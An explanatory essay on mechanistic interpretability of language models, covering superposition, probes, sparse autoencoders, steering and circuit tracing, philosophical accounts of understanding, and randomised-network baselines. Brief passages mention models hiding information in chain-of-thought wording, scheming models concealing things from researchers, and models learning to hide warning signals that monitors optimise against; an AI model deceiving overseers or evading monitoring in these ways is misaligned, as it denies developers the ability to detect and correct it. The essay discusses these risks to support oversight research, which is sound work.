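# What Counts as Useful Understanding of Neural Networks, and What Research into It Is Worth

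## How researchers look inside a trained network

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its behaviour. Researchers now mainly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which continue a text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. The companies that build these models have every number inside them and can rerun any computation, yet they usually cannot explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of these models in the opening lines of its collected interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

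Neural networks are hard to understand because nobody writes the rules they use to do a task. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each rule and can usually find it again. Developers of a neural network choose the layout of the arithmetic and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit the training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a living organism, because evolution also produces complicated mechanisms through simple principles. A developer who has all the weights can run the model to find out what it will output, but the weights have no labels that would explain the output.

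In an invented example, a chat model answers "tennis" when a user asks which sport Serena Williams plays, and "I don't know" when the user asks about Ilse Brandvoort, who does not exist. This is good behaviour, but the developer wants to know what causes it. The model may track internally whether a name is familiar, or it may react to something simpler, such as a foreign-looking surname, and so make up an answer about the next obscure person with a plain English surname.

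### Weights, activations and features

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they differ from input to input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of one of the network's linear steps, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. A thousand neurons therefore give an activation space of a thousand dimensions, and each input corresponds to a point in that space. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process it at each position. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is where researchers most often look.

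A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or a name belonging to somebody famous. Networks would be easier to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image networks do work this way, such as those that respond to curves, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

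So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, a lot of this one and a little less of that one. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly the list for "queen", as though one direction carried gender and another carried royalty. If features in general work this way, the activations h on any input are approximately a sum,

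h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It is not the whole truth, since some features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge, but most of the tools below lean on it.

### Superposition

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap, so anything that reads one feature also picks up traces of others. The overlapping arrangement is called superposition, and the traces are called interference.

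In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small example in which a single number carries two features, "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". French adds 1 to the number and a dog subtracts 1. A decoder that treats positive values as French and negative values as a dog is wrong only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two cancel to 0 and the decoder detects neither. If each feature appears independently in one text in a hundred, this happens in one text in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature. A purely linear decoder, which can only rescale the number and add a constant, never recovers more than half of that variation, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse (mostly absent) and the network has a non-linear way to filter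 out the interference.

Colour illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue at equal angles around a point on a flat plane, so that three features share two dimensions. A dark red made of only one third red then falls on the same spot as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, and their position on the plane can't distinguish them. If colours that mix all three are excluded, each remaining colour has its own spot.

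Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement on its own. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When they were sparse, it began to store extra features along overlapping directions. The researchers warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and the evidence from language models is less direct. In a 2023 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three such neurons identified the compound almost perfectly. This looks like superposition, although the researchers did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

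The developer with the Brandvoort question probably won't find a neuron for unfamiliar names by checking neurons one at a time.

### The tools, tried on one example

A probe is the easiest place to start. The developer runs the model on a few hundred famous names and a few hundred invented ones, records the activations at the last token of each name, and trains a small classifier on them, often just a weighted sum with a threshold. If the classifier also correctly sorts names outside its training set, including plain English surnames, then the activations carry information about familiarity and not just about spelling. This doesn't show that the model uses that information. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read this way even from networks with random weights. A bad score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. A linear probe would do poorly on the French-and-dog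 number, although both features are there.

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of features without naming them in advance. It is a separate network that takes in the model's activations, spreads them over a much wider layer in which almost every entry must be zero, and rebuilds the activations from the few entries that are left. Training minimises

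reconstruction error + λ × (number of active entries)

where λ sets the price of using one more entry. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and researchers give it a name by reading the texts that activate it. The hope is that the latents match the features that superposition had mixed together. The researcher picks the number of latents, though, so an SAE with millions of them does not show that the model has millions of features.

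An SAE might well give the developer a latent for unfamiliar names, because Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched for latents that fired on only one of these groups across all four types. One latent fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

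That is still a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the output, researchers can use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs (x becomes x + αd). If adding the unfamiliar-name direction makes the invented model answer "I don't know" to a question about Serena Williams, the direction has some influence on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about unknown items. The smaller Gemma 2 chat model declined to answer almost every time with the "unknown" direction added, and slightly less often than usual with the "known" direction added. The added vector had to be large, about twice as long as the activations. For comparison, they also steered with ten random latents at the same strength.

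In ablation, the researcher removes a component, or overwrites its value, and sees what changes. Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The size of the effect matters as much as whether there is one. When Gurnee and colleagues silenced one neuron that responded to French text, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently depended much less on that neuron.

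Patching is a finer kind of replacement. The developer runs the model on the Williams question, saves the activations, and copies them piece by piece into a run on the Brandvoort question. If a copied piece moves the answer towards "tennis", its layer and position matter. In Gemma, such experiments suggested that early attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) gather the name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the place where the answer forms. The later heads attend less to unknown names. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, which suggests that the direction works by reducing this attention.

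Pieces like these form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit for nearly the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They first built a stand-in for the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million sparse features. To do this they used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer does to its input. They then drew a graph of which features affected which others on a given question.

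The researchers found that features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and that features for known names suppress them. Michael Jordan's name has this effect, but the model has no facts about "Michael Batkin", so that name leaves the default refusal in place. When the researchers strengthened the known-name features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport more or less at random, such as chess. The same circuit helps explain why the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model could not name a paper of his.

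If the invented model works like Haiku, the developer should worry more about half-famous people than about complete unknowns such as Ilse Brandvoort. Neither a probe nor a steering experiment would have suggested that so directly. But the circuit is incomplete. Turning on the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network computes, is also uncertain, because the graph describes the stand-in and only experiments on Haiku itself can show that Haiku does the same.

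Developers can read a model's chain of thought without any of these tools. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and for Ilse Brandvoort that text might include "I can't place this name among any athletes". This gives the developer a plausible explanation within seconds. It may be correct, but faithfulness is a problem for written reasoning too. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a model may produce its reasons after the fact, use the text as scaffolding that helps it reach an answer without displaying the computation, or hide information in innocent-looking wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some tests of faithfulness, but their methods differ, and as of November 2026 no leading developer reported a comprehensive set.

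### Methods and aims

Researchers can use steering to test an explanation or simply to change what a model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, includes a table that separates methods from their purposes. White-box methods use a model's weights and activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning. The four category names below are the team's, and the examples continue the invented case.

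| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability: patching activations to find where "I don't know" comes from | Model internals: steering the model so that it admits ignorance more often |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability: reading the chain of thought about Ilse Brandvoort | Standard machine learning: training the model on more examples of "I don't know" |

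There is no generally agreed definition of mechanistic interpretability, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, and its team now considers everything in the table except standard machine learning to be within its scope. The table also helps researchers choose a baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. For example, a developer who only wants fewer made-up answers has no particular reason to use only methods from the top row, and should probably try adding a sentence to the prompt before training an SAE.

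Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Some want to reverse-engineer a network completely, explaining its whole computation in terms a person can follow. Others think partial understanding is enough if it helps with a particular task, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team switched from the first goal to the second during 2025, and now regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

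## What it means to understand a network

It is hard to choose between complete and partial understanding without defining understanding. Philosophers of science, most of whom had other sciences in mind, have a definition that suits neural networks well. Roughly, a person understands a system to the extent that they can work out how it would behave if things were different. A developer who understands why the chat model says "I don't know" about Ilse Brandvoort should be able to predict, without running the experiment, how it would respond if given the name of a minor footballer, or if somebody ablated one of the components involved.

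### Understanding as an ability

People easily confuse understanding with the feeling of having understood. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because bad explanations can satisfy people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, we often think we know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and are wrong. A neat circuit diagram with an English label on every feature could give an interpretability researcher the same false sense of understanding.

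On an older view, which Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces back at least to Aristotle, we go from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why it spilled when we learn the cause. But being told the cause may not be enough. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will probably still ask how. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, says that a person can possess a correct explanation without grasping it. For Strevens, grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it. A developer who can repeat "the model refuses because the name is unfamiliar", but has no idea which names the model would treat as unfamiliar, has the explanation but little grasp of it.

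Several philosophers therefore treat understanding as an ability. Their usual example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Grimm, whose account is close to James Woodward's work on causal explanation, describes the mechanic's knowledge as a map of variables joined by arrows. On his account, someone understands a system if they can imagine changing one variable and follow the arrows to the effects. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small map of this kind. Following its arrows from a name the model recognizes but knows nothing else about leads to a made-up answer.

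Alison Hills calls the same sort of ability "cognitive control". You might accept on somebody's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. If you understood the connection, you could use it to judge, for instance, whether the same reason covers a gift to a rich university. In de Regt's version, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). This depends partly on their skills, so the same theory may be intelligible to one group and not to another. A fair example of such recognition is seeing from the Haiku circuit that the model will have trouble with half-famous people, without running it on any of them.

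Not everyone thinks these abilities are special. Emily Sullivan points out that plain knowledge requires abilities too, since you know a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities are the ones scientists already use when they test explanations and reject the bad ones. The dispute matters less for interpretability than for philosophy, because on either view, a researcher who can't say what a model would do in a new case has given us little reason to think they understand it.

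Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this standard to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text around them on the internet. If somebody sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Still, anyone who had seen the apple result could have guessed that a label would make CLIP misclassify a banana too. The neurons would have been stronger evidence for the value of looking inside a network if they had led to a prediction that people couldn't have made by watching CLIP's mistakes.

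### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Understanding a network is an ability that a person has, but the person needs an explanation to work with. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

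A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that contains the network and may also include parts such as a rule for picking tokens or a search tool. If a chatbot says it can't find Ilse Brandvoort because its web search returned nothing, that is a good explanation of the system, but it doesn't meet the model-level condition. Explanations that rely on reading a chain of thought don't meet it either.

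An explanation is "ontic" if the things in it really exist. If someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, each step causes the next, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. An example from research is grokking, in which a network that seemed only to have memorised its training examples later begins to generalise. Varma and colleagues explained this by supposing that some circuits are more "efficient" than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this can count as a non-ontic explanation, because efficiency is a measure that the researchers hypothesised. Such an explanation may still be useful for predicting what will happen.

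A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps, and an explanation can fall short in several ways. Shark attacks predict ice cream sales but don't cause them, since hot weather and crowded beaches lead to both. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a purpose but leaves out the valves and muscles. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" relies on a law and leaves out the mechanism, which is that heated atoms vibrate more and so are further apart on average. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names a real component but skips the steps between the atoms and the weight.

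An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim "The model refuses whenever its internal state favours refusing" is not falsifiable, because whatever the model did, we could say its state had favoured it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be faithful in a demanding sense. In much interpretability work an explanation counts as faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call this behavioural faithfulness and ask for more. If an explanation predicts activations sᵢ at layer i, and the model's real activations there are xᵢ, then explanatory faithfulness requires

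sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from some chosen range D.

Two pupils may both answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, one from memory and the other by adding sevens. A description of the first pupil's method is behaviourally faithful to the second pupil, since it gives the same answer, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because the second pupil reached that answer a different way.

Checking whether a feature is "real" is harder than checking whether an aether is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that Hilary Putnam and others used for unobservable things in physics, such as electrons: if a theory keeps making successful new predictions, it would be a miracle if nothing like its entities existed. They apply it to explanations that predict the activations layer by layer and hold up when researchers intervene, but they admit that the statistical tests people run in practice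 may be much too weak to support the conclusion. Separately, they point out that anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along directions, so finding such features is not much evidence that the model's own features are like that.

The definition is meant to identify one kind of explanation without ranking it above others. An explanation that doesn't meet it, such as a good reading of a chain of thought, could be more useful than one that does.

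### Three hard cases

Suppose the developer prints out every weight in the chat model. With enough patience, anyone could then calculate the model's answer to any question by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. They call the complete record of the computation on one input the "straightforward explanation", and note that it amounts to a proof that this input gives this output. It seems to meet all four of their conditions, and it is perfectly faithful because its activations are the model's own. But the developer can't learn from it why the model can answer questions about one athlete and not another.

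The four conditions are therefore not enough for understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi present them only as necessary for an explanation to be mechanistic. The printout lacks the kind of brevity that helps a reader understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Daniel Wilkenfeld, who ties understanding to compression. On his account, a good explanation uses regularities to summarize a great many observations in a short form. Brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow.

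A perfect simulator is a harder case for the ability account. The developer already has one, because a second copy of the chat model can be used to predict correctly what the model will do on any input and after any change to its weights. With the copy, the developer can answer every what-if question, and so seems on this account to understand the model completely. But if having a copy were enough, nobody would need interpretability. The ability has to be the person's own, which is why de Regt's phrase about exact calculation matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken predictions without reasons to the prophecies of an oracle. If an AI tells you to buy a stock, you may trust it because it has been right before, but you would probably still want to hear something about the company, especially if the AI might be misleading you for its own ends.

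The simulator can still be useful. Some philosophers think that people can come to grasp causes by handling things and seeing what happens. A developer who played with the simulator for long enough might start to guess its answers, and would then understand something. A physicist who needs a pencil still understands physics, and there is no sharp line between using a tool and depending on one.

Suppose a developer has a steering direction that makes the chat model admit ignorance more often, but nobody knows why it works. The developer can control this behavior and reliably answer one what-if question, so on the ability account they understand a little. But they can't say whether the direction will still work after further training, or what else it changes. Ferrando and colleagues understood somewhat more about their direction in Gemma, because they also found that it reduced later heads'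 attention to the name. That finding links the intervention to a step in the model's computation and suggests where to look if the direction stops working.

It is usually easier to get from understanding a network to controlling it than from controlling it to understanding it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that an explanation that identifies the parts responsible for a behaviour also clarifies how that behaviour might be changed.

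### Degrees and levels

If understanding is the ability to answer new questions, it comes in degrees, because one developer may be able to answer more questions than another, or answer them more precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add, following the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, that somebody also has to choose how to measure precision. A developer who wants to nudge the model towards honesty can use a rough account, but one who has to guarantee that it will never invent a medical fact needs a more precise one.

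It also matters which questions a person wants to answer. In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. For the chat model, they might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | The Brandvoort case |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, and why it makes sense | Avoid making up facts about strangers |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps | Refuse by default, unless the name is familiar |
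| Implementation | The physical realisation | Matrix multiplications on a chip |

Researchers already know nearly everything about the implementation level, and most interpretability research aims at the algorithm. Understanding the algorithm may not explain what happens at higher levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from those of particle physics, and that a flock of birds or a market can be hard to understand from its members alone. The same could be true of many AI agents working together.

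Ordinary psychological descriptions are also high-level. "It doesn't recognise her, and it would rather admit that than guess" cites an aim and skips the steps, so it is not a mechanistic explanation. On the ability account, it still counts as some understanding if it predicts new cases correctly, which it probably does for completely unknown people. But it would have failed when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, because a model that preferred admitting ignorance to guessing should have declined to answer. The circuit explains this exception and suggests a better psychological description, which is that the model takes a familiar name as a sign that it knows the answer. Most people would probably find that description more useful than the graph that inspired it.

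Williams and colleagues would accept both descriptions. They argue that researchers should study behaviour and internals together, and that studying where a model fails can reveal which algorithm it uses. They also reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real or more mechanistic. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict and intervene.

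Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a well-trained network contains a unique idealised explanation for researchers to uncover. But they also hold that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do with it, which brings them closer to Williams and colleagues. A network can perform one computation that has many good descriptions. The two views still differ when two decompositions predict equally well. Williams and colleagues think both may be fine, whereas on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view at least one presumably fails to match the model somewhere.

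### Could anyone understand a whole network?

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, grants that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can measure progress without one. The top commenter on the post questions this point by proposing definitions and objecting to each.

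The commenter begins with "full human understanding", meaning that some particular person can answer any question about the AI without just passing the question to another system. This seems unattainable because the world is very detailed, an AI learns much of that detail, and no one can hold all of it in their head.

A defender might then say that the person doesn't need to hold everything in mind at once, only to be able to answer any given question with plenty of time to look up the relevant parts. The commenter replies that to do this perfectly, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong, which again requires all the detail. In the Brandvoort case, the developer might trace the whole refusal circuit correctly but miss a separate mechanism that switches it off when the question is in Portuguese.

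So the defender gives up on certainty and claims only that good heuristic arguments would make answers much more reliable than less ambitious methods can. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but the discovery of self-repair and negative heads made it look hard in practice. In self-repair, other components compensate for one that researchers have ablated. Negative heads are attention heads that make the model less likely to give the answer its other components promote. Both make it difficult to tell what a component contributes. The commenter also asks why the defender's weaker position should still be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

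This is a strong argument against the first definition. One reply is that it treats understanding too much like storage. Mechanics don't memorise the position of every molecule in an engine, and a developer might understand how a model stores and retrieves facts about athletes without knowing which athletes those are. How far this reply holds depends on how well networks can be compressed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose strong form implies that people could understand everything important about a network's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. The weaker form covers only most of the important behaviour. The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which play a part in the computation but which nobody could translate into human terms.

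They don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they say that a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers consider changing direction. They also suggest a generous standard for a short enough explanation. Its length might, for example, grow more slowly than the number of weights. If it grew as that number to the power 0.9, a model with a trillion weights would need an explanation about 63 billion symbols long.

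The ban on handing questions to another system should still allow people to learn from one. If an AI finds the explanation and a person learns to use it, that person may well understand the model. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling them something, but it seems to work when the listener already has the right background. For example, hearing "traffic" is enough to understand why a friend is late. But a developer who has to ask the AI again for every new case is still using it as an oracle.

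A defender could respond to the second step by saying that no science rules out every hidden exception. A mechanic can understand an engine without first proving that there is no second, hidden engine. This response is reasonable for most purposes, but less so for the scheming models that worry many safety researchers, because such a model might have a reason to hide something. Requiring researchers to check everywhere is too strict as a definition of understanding, but about right for someone who wants a guarantee.

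The name still marks some real differences after the retreat. Another commenter argues that pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which gives models an incentive to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead, and might be harder for a model to evade. Gao makes the related point that people who use a fix without knowing why it works can't tell when it will stop working. Both arguments require understanding that goes further than the immediate task, but not understanding of a whole network. The leading commenter accepts much of this, considers many of the ambitious projects more likely to apply to very different future systems, and wants them to continue. This commenter mainly objects to promising something that is probably impossible.

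A mathematician in the same discussion suggests that researchers might find a good mechanistic explanation for each small region of a model's possible inputs, but no single explanation that covers them all. This outcome would not fully suit either side. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness allows for it, because the definition always refers to a chosen range of inputs. A developer could then understand how the model handles athletes and films but still have to work out from scratch how it handles chemists.

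## When an explanation says something non-trivial

An explanation can fit every input tested and still contain almost no information about the network. A claim about a network is non-trivial if it could have been false, would not hold equally of an untrained network, and adds information beyond the model's outputs. "The model refuses whenever its internal state favours refusing" fails the first condition because no observation could contradict it. "The early layers carry information about which words are in the prompt" fails the second because it is true of nearly any network, trained or not. "Something in the model makes it say 'I don't know' about Ilse Brandvoort" fails the third because it adds nothing to what the user already saw.

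Researchers can test whether an explanation says something non-trivial. They can run the same method on an untrained network and compare the results. They can look for a contradictory explanation that the method supports equally well. They can also use the explanation to predict what will happen when somebody changes the model's internals, which nobody could tell from its ordinary answers. Many popular methods do badly on at least one of these tests.

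### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without allowing for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. In an early example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image models and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered, could still look plausible.

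SAEs have the same problem, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they used the trained model and several randomised versions. One was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights, and in a third they did this but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

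They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE. A language model read some texts that activated a latent, wrote a description of it, and used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated it. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

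The individual latents help explain this. In the model before training, one latent responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a fully randomised version, one responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. A random network still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that token, and a latent for a single token is very easy to describe.

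Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but not of randomised ones. Some latents in trained models covered many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. So SAEs may well find things that a model has learned, but a high average score doesn't show that they have. The result also depends on the data. In an earlier study of chess games, SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

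Ferrando and colleagues found a latent for unknown names in Gemma that looks like a better candidate for a non-trivial explanation than "trainers", because it responded to both invented players and invented films. An untrained network has learned no facts that could separate invented names from real ones, so running the same search on an untrained Gemma would show how much of that separation is possible from spelling alone.

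*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

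With 100 randomised copies, the test changed the conclusions from some familiar probing results. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, linear probes could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. Presumably the words in a review provide most of the answer, and random layers don't destroy them. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the copies. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it was already in the token embeddings.

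Another experiment examined the well-known finding that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the embeddings had passed through randomised layers, a probe still explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the randomised ones, slightly in the early layers and clearly by the last. The model's layers therefore learn some geography, though much less than the probe's raw score suggests. The embeddings are also trained, so this test shows only what the layers add. Testing whether training matters at all would require randomising the embeddings too.

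Such controls take little compute. Researchers can shuffle the labels, reset a single block of the network or rotate its activations at random, and several of these take no more compute than running the model once.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Beating an untrained network is a weak test of an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. The logical function XOR is small enough to show this by hand. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND), and to output 1 if both checks pass. Another is to check for "A only" and "B only", and to output 1 if either check passes.

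| A | B | OR | NAND | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network contains all four checks and outputs 1 if either method gives 1. One researcher deletes "A only" and "B only", finds that the rest still computes XOR, and reports a circuit made of OR and NAND. Another deletes OR and NAND and reports a circuit made of "A only" and "B only". Both circuits reproduce every output and are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

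Both are also incomplete, as interventions can show. Forcing "A only" to 1 while both inputs are 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit made of OR and NAND predicts 0. If OR is forced to 1 on the same inputs, the network again outputs 1, and the other circuit also wrongly predicts 0. Only an explanation that includes both circuits predicts both results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for an even simpler network, in which two neurons each copy the input.

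The labels can be ambiguous as well. A neuron that adds A and B takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the table. It computes OR if we count it as "on" above 0.5, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these readings, but often more than one remains.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, ran every possible circuit in it separately, and found 85 that made no errors. Then they looked for every way to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates so that each gate followed from the ones before it. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 labelled circuits in total.

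Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that matches it. Such matches are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activations thought to hold a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. With only two candidate algorithms, the team found 159 placements with a perfect score, including several for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this agreement determining where the network represents each variable.

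The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the benefit levelled off at about four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The problem might be milder in language models, but someone would have to show that without an exhaustive search, which nobody can run on them.

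Whether any of this matters depends on the purpose. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions in terms of different quantities and give the same predictions. In the XOR network, the ambiguity would matter to someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off, since disabling one route leaves the other working. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows ("either route is enough"), not just the one that the method happened to return. This is good advice even for people who think, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that a network has one ideal explanation, because they still need evidence that singles it out.

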